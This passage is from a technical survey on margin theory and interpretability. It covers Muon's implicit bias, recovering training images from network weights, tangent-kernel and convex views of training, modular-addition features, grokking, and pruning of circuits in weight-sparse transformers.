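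Something similar happens with Muon. Its exact update takes a lot of computation, so the standard version divides the gradient matrix by its norm plus a constant ε of 10⁻⁷, then applies a polynomial five times to push the singular values towards 1. In *From Spectral to Frobenius*, Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) proved that for linear classifiers on separable data, this version favours the Frobenius margin instead of the spectral one. The Frobenius norm is the Euclidean norm of all the entries in a matrix, so the limit is the same as for gradient descent.

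They explain that once the gradient is much smaller than ε, dividing it by its norm plus ε amounts to dividing it by a constant. Small singular values then stay small, and applying the polynomial five times multiplies them all by about the same factor. The update is therefore nearly proportional to the gradient, so Muon stays within a bounded distance of gradient descent.

Removing ε doesn't necessarily restore the spectral margin. Wu and colleagues consider a single example, a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. The ratio of the two diagonal weights is 2 for the Frobenius solution and 1 for the spectral one. With one application of a simpler cubic polynomial and no ε, the ratio is about 1.57, which matches neither. They recover the spectral margin by increasing the number of applications logarithmically during training. A run that stops while its gradients are still much larger than 10⁻⁷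 never reaches the stage where ε dominates, so this theorem may also have little bearing on practical training.

### Recovering training images from the weights

The KKT conditions have one striking use. They express a network's weights in terms of its training examples, so someone who has the weights can try to solve for the examples. Haim and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, did this by searching for inputs xᵢ and multipliers λᵢ that make

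‖θ − Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇f(θ; xᵢ)‖²

as small as possible, and they recovered recognisable training images from small networks. *On the Reconstruction of Training Data from Group Invariant Networks* (2024) compares this with activation maximisation, which searches for inputs that the model assigns most strongly to a class. That method needs no theorem about training, whereas the KKT method comes directly from one.

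A linear classifier would not reveal its data this way, because it has only one weight vector and infinitely many sets of examples could add up to it. In a two-layer ReLU network, each hidden unit j gives a separate equation:

wⱼ = vⱼ Σ λᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, summed over the examples that activate unit j

Different units are active on different images, so their weights are different mixtures of the same images. A network with 1,000 hidden units and inputs of 784 pixels has 785,000 weights, and each weight gives one equation. If 500 images lie on the margin, their pixels and multipliers make 392,500 unknowns, about half the number of equations.

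The method can recover only training examples on the margin, because the others have λᵢ = 0 and drop out of the equation. It also assumes that training has continued long enough for the KKT conditions to hold approximately. *Data Reconstruction* (2026) notes that an attacker can recover more images, and at better quality, from networks trained on fewer examples.

But having more equations than unknowns doesn't ensure a unique answer. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) proves that in two-layer ReLU networks a very different dataset can satisfy the same conditions. Suppose all the training examples are on the margin and some direction z is at right angles to every one of them. Such a direction always exists when there are fewer examples than pixels. Each unit's weights are a combination of training examples, so they are also at right angles to z, and moving an input along z doesn't change the network's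 output. We can therefore replace each xᵢ with the pair xᵢ + cz and xᵢ − cz, give each point half of xᵢ's multiplier, and get the same weights for any c.

The attacker therefore needs to know something else about the data. If the inputs are photographs with pixel values between 0 and 1, a large c would take the pixels out of that range, which limits the alternatives but may not eliminate them. *Data Reconstruction* calls the theory behind the method incomplete and stresses that the true examples may not be identifiable when such prior knowledge is weak. It is also unclear whether the attack works on models trained with Adam. Gronich and Vardi cite a recent argument that an ℓ∞ bias makes reconstruction difficult, but their own results show that Adam often lacks that bias, and they leave the question open.

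Even so, people used a theorem about training to recover training data from a neural network in a way they could not have done without it. But recovering a training image of a cat doesn't tell an attacker how the network recognises cats.

### Very wide networks and convex reformulations

Two other lines of work avoid the problem of poor optima by relating network training to a convex problem. The first concerns very wide networks. With a suitable starting scale, each weight in such a network needs to move only slightly to fit the data, so the output stays close to its linear approximation:

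f(θ; x) ≈ f(θ₀; x) + ∇f(θ₀; x) · (θ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the starting point. The gradients at θ₀ act as fixed features, and their dot products define the neural tangent kernel. Training is then as well understood as training a linear model. With squared error, gradient descent converges quickly to a global minimum close to θ₀.

The diagonal network that started with a = 10 behaves this way. Its weights hardly moved, and it reached (0.4, 0.8), the same solution as ordinary least squares from zero. The sparse solution appeared only when the weights moved far relative to their starting size. Tangent kernel theory therefore covers the case where a network doesn't learn new features, but most attempts to understand a network are about the features it has learned.

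Width alone doesn't guarantee that the approximation holds throughout training. Ji and Telgarsky trained a two-layer network with 10,000 hidden units on simple artificial data. Its predictions kept changing after it classified every example correctly, and they did not come close to those of the max-margin classifier for the tangent kernel.

The second approach, from Mert Pilanci and Tolga Ergen, rewrites the training of a two-layer ReLU network with weight decay as a convex problem. On a fixed dataset, a hidden unit has only finitely many patterns of being active or inactive across the examples, and for any one pattern the unit is linear. Pilanci and Ergen give each pattern its own weight vector, add constraints that keep the vector consistent with the pattern, and penalise the vector's length. The resulting problem is convex, and if the network has enough hidden units, the solution translates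 back into a provably optimal network.

In the two-input example of Vardi and colleagues, there are four patterns, and the corresponding convex problem gives the solution with ‖θ‖² of about 3.9 that gradient descent did not reach. But the number of patterns grows very quickly, to about 5 × 10²¹ for 1,000 examples with ten features in general position. Like the search for an optimal decision tree, the reformulation can certify the best model in a class, but it takes too much computation for anything beyond small problems unless someone accepts an approximation.

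### Assumptions that fail for language models

Language models break most of the assumptions behind the margin theorems.

| Assumption | What happens in language-model training |
|---|---|
| The model fits every training example, and the loss tends to zero | The same text can have several continuations, so some uncertainty remains |
| The network is homogeneous | Transformers contain skip connections and normalisation layers |
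| Nothing limits the size of the weights | Developers commonly use weight decay |
| Training continues indefinitely | Runs stop after a fixed budget, often after only a few passes over the data |
| Each step uses the whole dataset | Each step uses a small batch |

The first failure removes the reason for the weights to grow without limit. Suppose a phrase appears four times in the training text, followed three times by one word and once by another. The loss is lowest when the model gives the first word a probability of 75%, which means a difference of log 3, or about 1.1, between the two words' scores. A larger difference would raise the loss.

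Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, break homogeneity because different parts of the network scale differently with the weights. If the output is a · x + a · v · max(0, w · x), multiplying every weight by c multiplies the first term by c and the second by c³. Ji and Telgarsky still saw the margins converge in a convolutional network with skip connections and constant terms, so their conclusion may hold for networks their proof doesn't cover.

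Theorists have addressed some of the other differences separately. According to Gronich and Vardi, researchers have shown that for smooth models, the limits of Adam with weight decay satisfy the KKT conditions for minimising the loss with a cap on the largest weight. Others have shown that using batches in a fixed order can change Adam's bias even in linear models. None of these results covers a transformer trained on text with all of these features at once. Small networks without skip connections, trained for thousands of passes on a task with exact answers, fit the assumptions much more closely.

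## Predicting learned features from the margin: the case of modular addition

Modular addition is such a task. The input is two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1, where p is a prime, and the right answer is the remainder of a + b after division by p. With p = 5, 2 + 4 gives 1. Researchers first reverse-engineered trained networks to find the features they use for this task. Theorists then proved that a simpler type of network must use the same kind of features to achieve the largest margin.

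### The algorithm inside a trained network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for p = 113. By analysing its weights, they found that it adds numbers by rotating around a circle:

1. It turns a and b into the angles 2πka/p and 2πkb/p, which it stores as sines and cosines. The whole number k is called the frequency.
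2. It adds the angles by multiplying sines and cosines, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. It gives each candidate answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which reaches its peak of 1 only at the right answer.

The network does this for several frequencies at once and adds up the scores. With p = 5, a = 2 and b = 4, the scores are as follows.

| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Average over frequencies 1 to 4 |
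|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.25 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.25 |

Frequencies 3 and 4 give the same scores as 2 and 1, so only (p − 1)/2 frequencies are distinct. Using all of them widens the gap between the right answer's score and the highest wrong score from 0.69 to 1.25.

The gap matters more for larger p. With p = 113 and one frequency, the best wrong answer scores 0.998. The transformer used five of the 56 frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If we weight them equally, the best wrong answer averages about 0.52, so these five give almost half the gap that all 56 would.

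Ablations supported this account of the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 were close to a simple function of a single frequency. But this evidence comes from one trained network and doesn't explain why training produced waves.

### What the largest margin requires

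Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, studied a simpler network, with one hidden layer that squares its inputs. Its score for answer c is

f(a, b)[c] = Σᵢ (uᵢ(a) + vᵢ(b))² wᵢ(c)

Each hidden unit i has three lists of p weights: uᵢ for the first number, vᵢ for the second and wᵢ for the answers. The margin on a pair is the score of the right answer minus the highest score of any wrong answer, and the network's margin is the smallest margin over all pairs.

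Morwani and colleagues fix the size of the weights with the L2,3 norm, which takes the Euclidean length of each unit's weights, adds up the cubes of these lengths and takes the cube root. They proved that with at least 4(p − 1) hidden units and all p² pairs as training data, the largest margin at norm 1 is

√(2/27) / (√p (p − 1))

Every network that achieves it has two properties:

- Each hidden unit has a single frequency k. Its weights are u(a) = λ cos(2πka/p + φᵤ), v(b) = λ cos(2πkb/p + φᵥ) and w(c) = λ cos(2πkc/p + φᵤ + φᵥ).
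- Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one hidden unit.

This is a characterisation guarantee, and an unusually specific one, because it gives the shape of the weights inside the network.

Morwani and colleagues also construct a network that fits the data without waves, by memorising the addition table with two hidden units for each pair. For the pair (2, 4), both units have a weight of 1 on a = 2, but their weights on b = 4 are 1 and −1. The first unit squares the sum of its weights on the two inputs and adds the result to the right answer's score, while the second subtracts its square. On (2, 4) the squares are 4 and 0. If only one of the two numbers matches, both squares are 1 and cancel. The network therefore gives the right answer a positive score and every other answer 0, but its weights are spread evenly over all frequencies. With p = 71, its margin is only about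 a sixth of the maximum, even after we rescale the weights to make it as large as possible.

### Proof by a certificate pair

A certificate pair consists of a network θ* and a probability distribution q* over the training pairs. Among all networks of norm at most 1, θ* has the largest average margin when we draw training pairs from q*. Among all distributions, q* gives θ* the smallest average margin, so it assigns positive probability only to pairs on which θ* has its smallest margin.

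Such a pair proves that θ* has the largest possible margin. For any other network θ of norm at most 1,

smallest margin of θ ≤ average margin of θ under q* ≤ average margin of θ* under q* = smallest margin of θ*

For a hard-margin support vector machine, the dual weights divided by their sum serve as q*.

In modular addition all pairs are alike, so Morwani and colleagues take q* to be uniform. The highest wrong score is awkward because it depends on all the hidden units together, so they first replace it with the average wrong score. The average margin then splits into a separate term for each unit, proportional to

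Σₖ û(k) v̂(k) ŵ(−k)

where û(k), v̂(k) and ŵ(k) give the amplitude and phase of frequency k in the unit's three lists of weights. The norm limits the sum of the squared amplitudes. A unit that puts everything into one frequency, with all three amplitudes equal to 1, gets a product of 1. Splitting evenly between two frequencies lowers each amplitude to about 0.71 and each product to 0.35, for a total of only 0.71. The best hidden units therefore have a single frequency.

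The average score of the wrong answers equals the highest only if they all tie. In the p = 5 example, they tie when we use every frequency but not when we use frequency 1 alone. Morwani and colleagues complete the certificate by constructing a network of 4(p − 1) single-frequency units in which all wrong answers tie and every pair has the same margin. Any other network with the largest margin must do equally well against q*. It too can contain only single-frequency units, and it must use every frequency, because otherwise its wrong answers could not all tie.

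Morwani and colleagues connect this to training with an earlier theorem about minimising the loss plus a penalty on the norm. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the margin of the global minimum approaches the largest possible one. They don't prove that gradient descent finds the global minimum, and for networks in general it may not. Their claim that training doesn't reach solutions like the memorising network because those solutions have a smaller margin therefore rests partly on experiments.

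### Experiments with one hidden layer

Morwani and colleagues trained networks with 500 hidden units on addition modulo 71. They doubled the learning rate ten times during training because the gradients shrink as the loss falls. With squared activations and an L2,3 penalty, the margin approached the predicted maximum, nearly every unit had a single frequency, and all 35 frequencies appeared in roughly equal numbers of units.

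They also tried a ReLU network with an ordinary Euclidean penalty, which the theorem doesn't cover. In a typical unit, the strongest frequency accounted for about 90% of the power, and together the units again covered all the frequencies.

The method also works for some other tasks with an exact rule. In one, the answer is the product of 4 of 10 inputs, each +1 or −1. Under the theorem, every active unit must give zero weight to the six irrelevant inputs and weights of equal size to the four relevant ones. A trained network of 40 units came close to this.

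*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extends the addition theorem to sums of any number n of inputs. The construction needs 2^(2n−2) × (p − 1) hidden units. For p = 47, that is 184 units for two inputs and 2,944 for four. A four-input network with 2,944 units, trained on half of the 4.9 million possible input combinations, learned single-frequency units that covered all 23 frequencies.

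### Fewer frequencies in transformers

The theorem says that every frequency must appear, but Nanda and colleagues' transformers used only a few.

| Network | p | Frequencies available | Frequencies found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, squared activation (Morwani and colleagues) | 71 | 35 | 35 |
| One hidden layer, four inputs (Li and colleagues) | 47 | 23 | 23 |
| Transformer, main run (Nanda and colleagues) | 113 | 56 | 5 |
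| Transformer, four other seeds | 113 | 56 | 3 or 4 |
| Transformers with other sizes, data or moduli, with weight decay | 53 to 113 | 26 to 56 | 2 to 5 |
| Transformers with dropout instead of weight decay | 113 | 56 | 5 to 9 |

Dropout switches off random hidden units during training. The specific frequencies also varied from seed to seed. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the same contrast in earlier work, where networks with one hidden layer learned about half as many frequencies as there are numbers and one-layer transformers learned far fewer.

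This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the transformers differ from its network in their architecture, activation and norm, and in how much of the data they were trained on. The norm may matter a good deal, because in the squared network a unit's output grows with the cube of the Euclidean norm of its weights. If n equal units have a total Euclidean norm of 1, each has norm 1/√n, and their combined output is proportional to n × (1/√n)³ = 1/√n. A Euclidean penalty would therefore favour fewer units, while the L2,3 norm is neutral about their number. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, a unit's output grows with the square of its Euclidean norm, so the Euclidean penalty is neutral there. A transformer multiplies more layers of weights together, so weight decay may push it towards a few frequencies, though Morwani and colleagues don't prove this.

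For someone inspecting a transformer, the theorem makes waves a good thing to look for. It would be misleading about how many there are.

### Clock and pizza

Networks can also use the same circle in different ways. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two versions of a one-layer transformer with p = 59. One used ordinary attention, which lets a transformer combine information from different positions in its input. The other used constant attention, so it just added the representations of a and b before the hidden layer.

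The network with ordinary attention used the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock. The other used a different one, the pizza. It takes the midpoint of the two points on the circle, which lies inside the circle, and works out the answer from the direction of that midpoint. For each frequency, the scores are

clock: cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

pizza: |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

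The extra factor in the pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On a twelve-hour clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both midpoints are at the centre. The pizza formula therefore gives both pairs the same scores, although their sums are 8 and 10. When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, and both formulas always rank the right answer first. But with p = 59, the pizza's scores for nearly opposite numbers shrink to less than 3% of their full size. An analyst therefore can't tell from accuracy which algorithm a network uses, even though the pizza has much weaker margins on some pairs.

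Zhong and colleagues distinguished the clock and pizza algorithms by examining the networks' scores. When they kept only one circle in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. With three circles, that network was right on 91.4% of pairs, while the one with ordinary attention was right on all of them. They attribute which algorithm each network learns to the operations that are easy for it. The clock has to multiply its inputs, which attention can do, whereas the pizza needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs. As they varied attention strength and network width, the networks switched abruptly between the two algorithms. Some networks ran several imperfect pizza algorithms in parallel, and others didn't use circles at all.

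A list of a network's features does not fully describe its algorithm, because two networks can both have single-frequency units covering every frequency and still score the answers differently. In Morwani and colleagues' max-margin network, which has separate weights for a and b, all wrong answers get the same score. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a network with squared activations and the same weights for both numbers raises the scores of 2a and 2b (modulo p), even when the frequencies and phases are perfectly balanced. For p = 5, a = 2 and b = 4, the right answer, 1, scores 1.5 in suitable units, while 4 and 3 score 0.25, and 0 and 2 score −1.

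### Which frequency wins

A theorem about the largest margin describes the end of training. Two 2026 papers study how networks get there. The one by He and colleagues follows each hidden unit from its random starting weights, which mix all frequencies. While the weights are small, the frequencies grow independently. A frequency grows faster if it starts with a large amplitude and if the phase of its output weights is close to twice the phase of its input weights, as the final solution requires. The frequency with the best combination of starting amplitude and phase comes to dominate the unit.

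Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derive similar equations. If a frequency's phases are aligned and its three amplitudes all equal m, m grows at the rate Cm² − λm, where C is a constant and λ is the strength of weight decay. Suppose C = 1, there is no weight decay, and two frequencies in one hidden unit start with amplitudes of 0.02 and 0.01. At time 49, the first has reached 1 and the second only about 0.02, so the ratio between them has grown from 2 to about 50. With λ = 0.015, the first still grows, but the second shrinks towards zero. Weight decay thus sets a threshold, and hidden units in which no frequency starts above it die out.

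This suggests another reason wide networks cover every frequency. He and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 512 hidden units on all pairs for p = 23, using a variant of Adam and no special norm, and found all 11 frequencies. If each unit's frequency were random, each frequency would end up in about 47 units, and the chance that any would be missing would be negligible. Finding every frequency in a trained network is therefore weak evidence that training maximised the margin.

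The analysis by He and colleagues begins by splitting the weights into waves. Wang and colleagues object that this presupposes the answer, and start from the training data instead. If a is fixed, the right answer is b shifted by a places around the circle. The matrices for these shifts all have the same eigenvectors, which are the waves. The early gradients depend on the data through these matrices, so each frequency evolves independently of the others. But both papers analyse two-layer networks with small starting weights, and neither explains which five frequencies a particular transformer will use.

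### When generalisation appears

Morwani and colleagues' theorem assumes that the training data contain every pair, so there are no new inputs to generalise to. With only some of the pairs, a network may show grokking, where it fits the training data quickly but does badly on other pairs until much later in training. Nanda and colleagues saw this with 30% to 50% of the pairs. With 60% or more, the network generalised at once, and with 20% or less it had not generalised after 40,000 passes over the data.

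In Nanda and colleagues' main run, the network had memorised the training pairs after about 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, it gradually came to compute its answers with the five key frequencies, while the test loss hardly changed. The test loss fell only between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, when weight decay removed what remained of the memorised solution. They measured the earlier progress by computing the loss from the five key frequencies alone, so they had to analyse the finished network first. They say they have no general way to predict when the test loss will fall.

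*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) explains the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing, for networks trained with squared error and very weak weight decay. Once such a network fits its training data, its weights stay close to the set of weights with zero loss and move along that set in the direction that shrinks them fastest. A simple example is the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with one training example, 1 + 1 = 2. From (−1, 1), training soon reaches about (0, 2), which fits the example but gives 2 for 3 + 1. Weight decay then slowly moves the weights to (1, 1), which adds any two numbers correctly. Halving the weight decay doubles the time this second stage takes.

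Shrinking weights can't fully explain grokking. In He and colleagues' experiments, the weights were still growing when the test loss fell sharply. The experiments used a multiclass version of the logistic loss, which finite weights can't bring to zero, so Musat's theorem doesn't apply.

The amount of weight decay can also determine whether a network generalises at all. Wang and colleagues trained on 80% of the pairs and assigned random answers to a tenth of them.

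| Weight decay | Pairs with random answers | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Memorised | All wrong |
| 0.0001 | Almost all memorised | Almost all right |
| 0.0005 | Not memorised | Mostly right |
| 0.001 | Training did not converge | Training did not converge |

With a weight decay of 0.0001, the network learned both the rule and the exceptions. A test on unseen pairs would not have revealed that it had memorised hundreds of wrong answers.

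### What still needed inspection

Nanda and colleagues found the waves by examining weights. To explain them, Morwani and colleagues proved that, in the network their theorem covers, any solution without the waves has a margin below the maximum. Inspecting the weights could not have shown this. An analyst can also check the margin of a network of this type. If it is well below the maximum, the hidden units needn't have the predicted form.

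Researchers learned other facts about the transformers only by inspecting them. In Nanda and colleagues' main run, the weights that represent the input numbers contained six strong frequencies, one of which the rest of the network hardly used. Researchers needed ablations and comparisons of the scores to tell which frequencies mattered and whether a network was using the clock or the pizza algorithm.

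The proof also depends on knowing the rule that generates the data. Morwani and colleagues could guess q* because addition treats all pairs alike, and they could evaluate each hidden unit because they knew the right answer for every pair. Wang and colleagues' method requires only statistics of the training data, and they also applied it to XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit. They derived the pattern the weights should form and then observed it in trained networks.

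## Sparse weights and sparse features in neural networks

Researchers could find the waves in the weights of modular-addition networks because the networks were small and the task had an exact rule. Language models are much harder to read. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts. Researchers have tried to undo this with sparsity. Some force most of a network's weights to zero during training. Others leave the network unchanged and look for a sparse description of its activations, the numbers its units compute for a given input.

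### Training with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers in which as few as one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They used AdamW, a common version of Adam. After each step, they kept the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started training with no limit on the number of nonzero weights and usually tightened the limit over the first half of the run. Weights set to zero still received updates, so a weight could become nonzero again if its new absolute value was large enough.

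This guarantees sparsity by construction, because the program deletes the surplus weights at every step. But it doesn't guarantee that the program keeps the best weights. Suppose a linear model computes 1 × a + 0.1 × b, where a ranges from 0 to 1 and b from 0 to 100. Keeping only the larger weight preserves a term that never exceeds 1 and deletes one that can reach 10. Transformers rescale their activations, which limits such differences. The rule is still a heuristic, though, so unlike optimal decision trees, these models come with no certificate of optimality.

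Gao and colleagues settled many details by trial and error. They found a bug that made some parts of the model become sparse too abruptly and kept it because fixing it seemed to make the models very slightly worse. They also allowed one dense component, a table that scores every possible next token from the current token alone, so that the sparse weights don't have to memorise common pairs of tokens.

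If the weight from one unit to another is zero, the first does not directly affect the second on any input. In a dense model, an analyst would instead have to show that a small weight never matters, even though its effect depends on the inputs.

### Pruning a model down to a circuit

Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string.

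For each task, they looked for a circuit, a small part of the network that can do the task without the rest. A circuit's nodes are single units, such as a neuron or one channel of the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Its edges are the nonzero weights between those nodes. They removed nodes by mean ablation, which fixes a node's value at its average over the training text. They used an optimiser to select which nodes to keep, with a penalty on the number kept. The result was the smallest circuit they found that reached a target loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

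At any given task loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted the training text equally well. When Gao and colleagues removed only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

Measuring a circuit's size mainly by its number of edges favours sparse models. If each of 20 nodes in a dense model reads from all 20 nodes in another group, the circuit has 400 edges. If only one weight in 16 were nonzero, the same 40 nodes would have 25 edges. The number of edges could therefore fall 16-fold without reducing the number of units that someone has to understand.

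Making a model sparser without changing its size shrank its circuits but made it worse at predicting code. Increasing the model's size while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same led to smaller circuits and better predictions.

### Closing strings and counting brackets

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to describe completely:

1. In an early layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
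2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.
3. The sign of that value determines which closing mark the model predicts.

The two neurons and the attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. The structural guarantee helps here because an analyst could examine the other 32 by hand. In a dense model with 2,048 channels, a single neuron would have 4,096 connections, since it would read from and write to every channel.

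In the bracket task, the model has to predict whether one or two closing brackets come at the end of a row in a list. One channel detects opening brackets, an attention head averages this signal over the preceding text, and a second head compares the average with a threshold. If the average exceeds it, the model closes two brackets.

Because the model averages instead of counting, Gao and colleagues could predict when it would fail. If each opening bracket contributes 1 and the context has 20 tokens, the average is 0.05 with one open bracket and 0.10 with two, so a threshold of 0.075 separates them. In a 40-token context, two open brackets average only 0.05, so the model would be expected to close just one. The full, unpruned model failed this way on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also made the sparse model close too many brackets by putting unmatched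 opening brackets in a comment before the list.

These predictions are better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's size is, because they concern the full model on inputs outside the original task. But the explanation took a lot of manual work. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. For the bracket circuit, they removed redundant parts and rescaled two nodes to compensate. The circuit's six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts they left out have another 1,217. The researchers thought this circuit would be hard to trace without a task to start from.

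### The cost of sparse training

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, but they lose most of that speed when the nonzero weights are scattered. Gao and colleagues expect some improvement but think sparse models of this type are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones. They also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still lists both problems.

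One way around the inefficiency of sparse models is to train one alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at each layer. In a preliminary test, Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model, which was reading a string that opened with a double quotation mark, became much more likely to close it with a single one. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. The bridges may let people study dense models through sparse ones, but two successful edits don't show that the two models compute everything the same way.

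Some nodes in the sparse models still mix several concepts, especially in harder tasks. Others carry information in how strongly they activate as well as whether they activate, so a label such as "inside a list" explains only part of what they do.

### Are the pruned circuits faithful?

A circuit is faithful if it does the task in the same way as the full model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing, a stricter test than mean ablation. Causal scrubbing replaces a supposedly irrelevant node's value with values it takes on other inputs, rather than with its average, and early results suggested that this was much harder for the circuits to pass than mean ablation. Causal scrubbing also requires that any two values with the same supposed meaning be interchangeable. Some circuits came close to meeting this requirement, but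 many did not.

Pruning could create a mechanism that the full model doesn't have. Suppose ten nodes affect the score of some word. When a sentence contains a male name, five of them add 1 and five subtract 1, so the name doesn't change the full model's score. If pruning keeps only the five that add 1, a male name raises the pruned circuit's score by 5.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) cites a February 2026 replication by Drori as a caution against judging circuits only by their size and loss. Drori trained sparse and dense transformers on simple stories and pruned them on three language tasks. The main result mostly held up, even though Drori counted nodes instead of edges. On two tasks the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, but on the third only some of them did, and the difference was smaller.

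In one task, the model had to continue a sentence such as "when Rita smiled" with "he" or "she". Drori then changed the correct answers to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, which no competent model would predict. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers with over 95% accuracy. The real task needed only about 10 nodes, so the results of pruning do depend on what the model has learned. But a small circuit with a low loss is not enough to show that the model performs a task.

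Some nodes also changed roles. One responded to male names in the full model and to female names after pruning. An attention head focused on the name in the full model, but in the circuit it attended equally to every word and received the information by a different route.

The most worrying result came from sentences with two people, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". Drori pruned on sentences where the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun from the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second person's. The second method fails when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on about 81% of such sentences. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss, but many of those 77 circuits were wrong on almost every same-gender sentence.

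Drori deleted nodes by setting them to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits, but suggests that Gao and colleagues' mean ablation may be more faithful. But with mean ablation, even choosing a pronoun took about 100 nodes. Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed and does not judge sparse training itself. The bracket circuit also correctly predicted what the full model would do on new inputs, which many of Drori's circuits failed to do.

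Normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard size, probably account for part of the problem. Pruning shrinks the activations and these layers amplify what remains, so a few nodes can have the effect of many. When Drori kept the normalisation scales of the full model, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in one model and worse in another, so it is unclear whether they also became more faithful.

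Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, limited this amplification and compared only circuits that reproduced their models' decisions equally well. Zhang trained image classifiers in the ordinary way, removed 70% or 90% of their weights, and then retrained them briefly. The pruned models' circuits had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights, respectively, than the original model's, but slightly more nodes. A circuit for recognising one class used 15.0% of the nodes in the original model, and 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more in the pruned models.

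Counting weights and counting nodes therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether pruning made the decisions simpler. Zhang's experiment shows that many zero weights are not, by themselves, evidence of simpler decisions. It doesn't test sparse training, in which a model can adapt to the sparsity limit from early on.

### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit explains what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do other things elsewhere. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead tried to describe when a single weight matters across all the text a model might read.

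The method sets one weight to zero and finds the places in the text where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads these passages and proposes up to 100 short rules, written as Python functions, for when the weight matters. To test a rule, the researchers restore the weight only where the rule applies, and then only where it does not. Suppose deleting the weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the rule applies removes 0.0009 of that increase, and restoring it everywhere else removes 0.0001, the rule accounts for 90% of the weight's effect on both checks. A rule passes if it scores at least 75% on each check and applies to no more than half of the text.

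One weight in Gao and colleagues' model mattered almost only at the words "import" and "from". A neuron that responded to numbers had nine incoming weights, several of which mattered for numbers of different lengths.

The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed. The last column uses the strictest test, because a weight's average score over ten samples of new text had to be high and reliably above a baseline.

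| Model | Text used to write the rule | One sample of new text | Ten samples of new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories (Drori) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories (Drori) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract's range of 12 to 31% for sparse models doesn't match any column of the paper's table of rates. The 15.0% and 9.6% figures are safer to quote because the paper defines exactly which weights count towards them. Both figures exclude zero weights, which need no explanation.

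Drori's two models give the fairest comparison, since they share an architecture and a training text. In that pair, sparse training made individual weights about six times as likely to have a reliable explanation. The exact rates depend on the method. Changing the language model that writes the rules moved the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

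Even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights failed the strictest test. Some of these weights may have a clear role that the rules can't express, because the rules refer to nearby tokens and can't easily capture meaning or keep track of earlier text. A rule for when a weight matters is also only part of an explanation, because it doesn't describe what the weight then does.

### Interference weights

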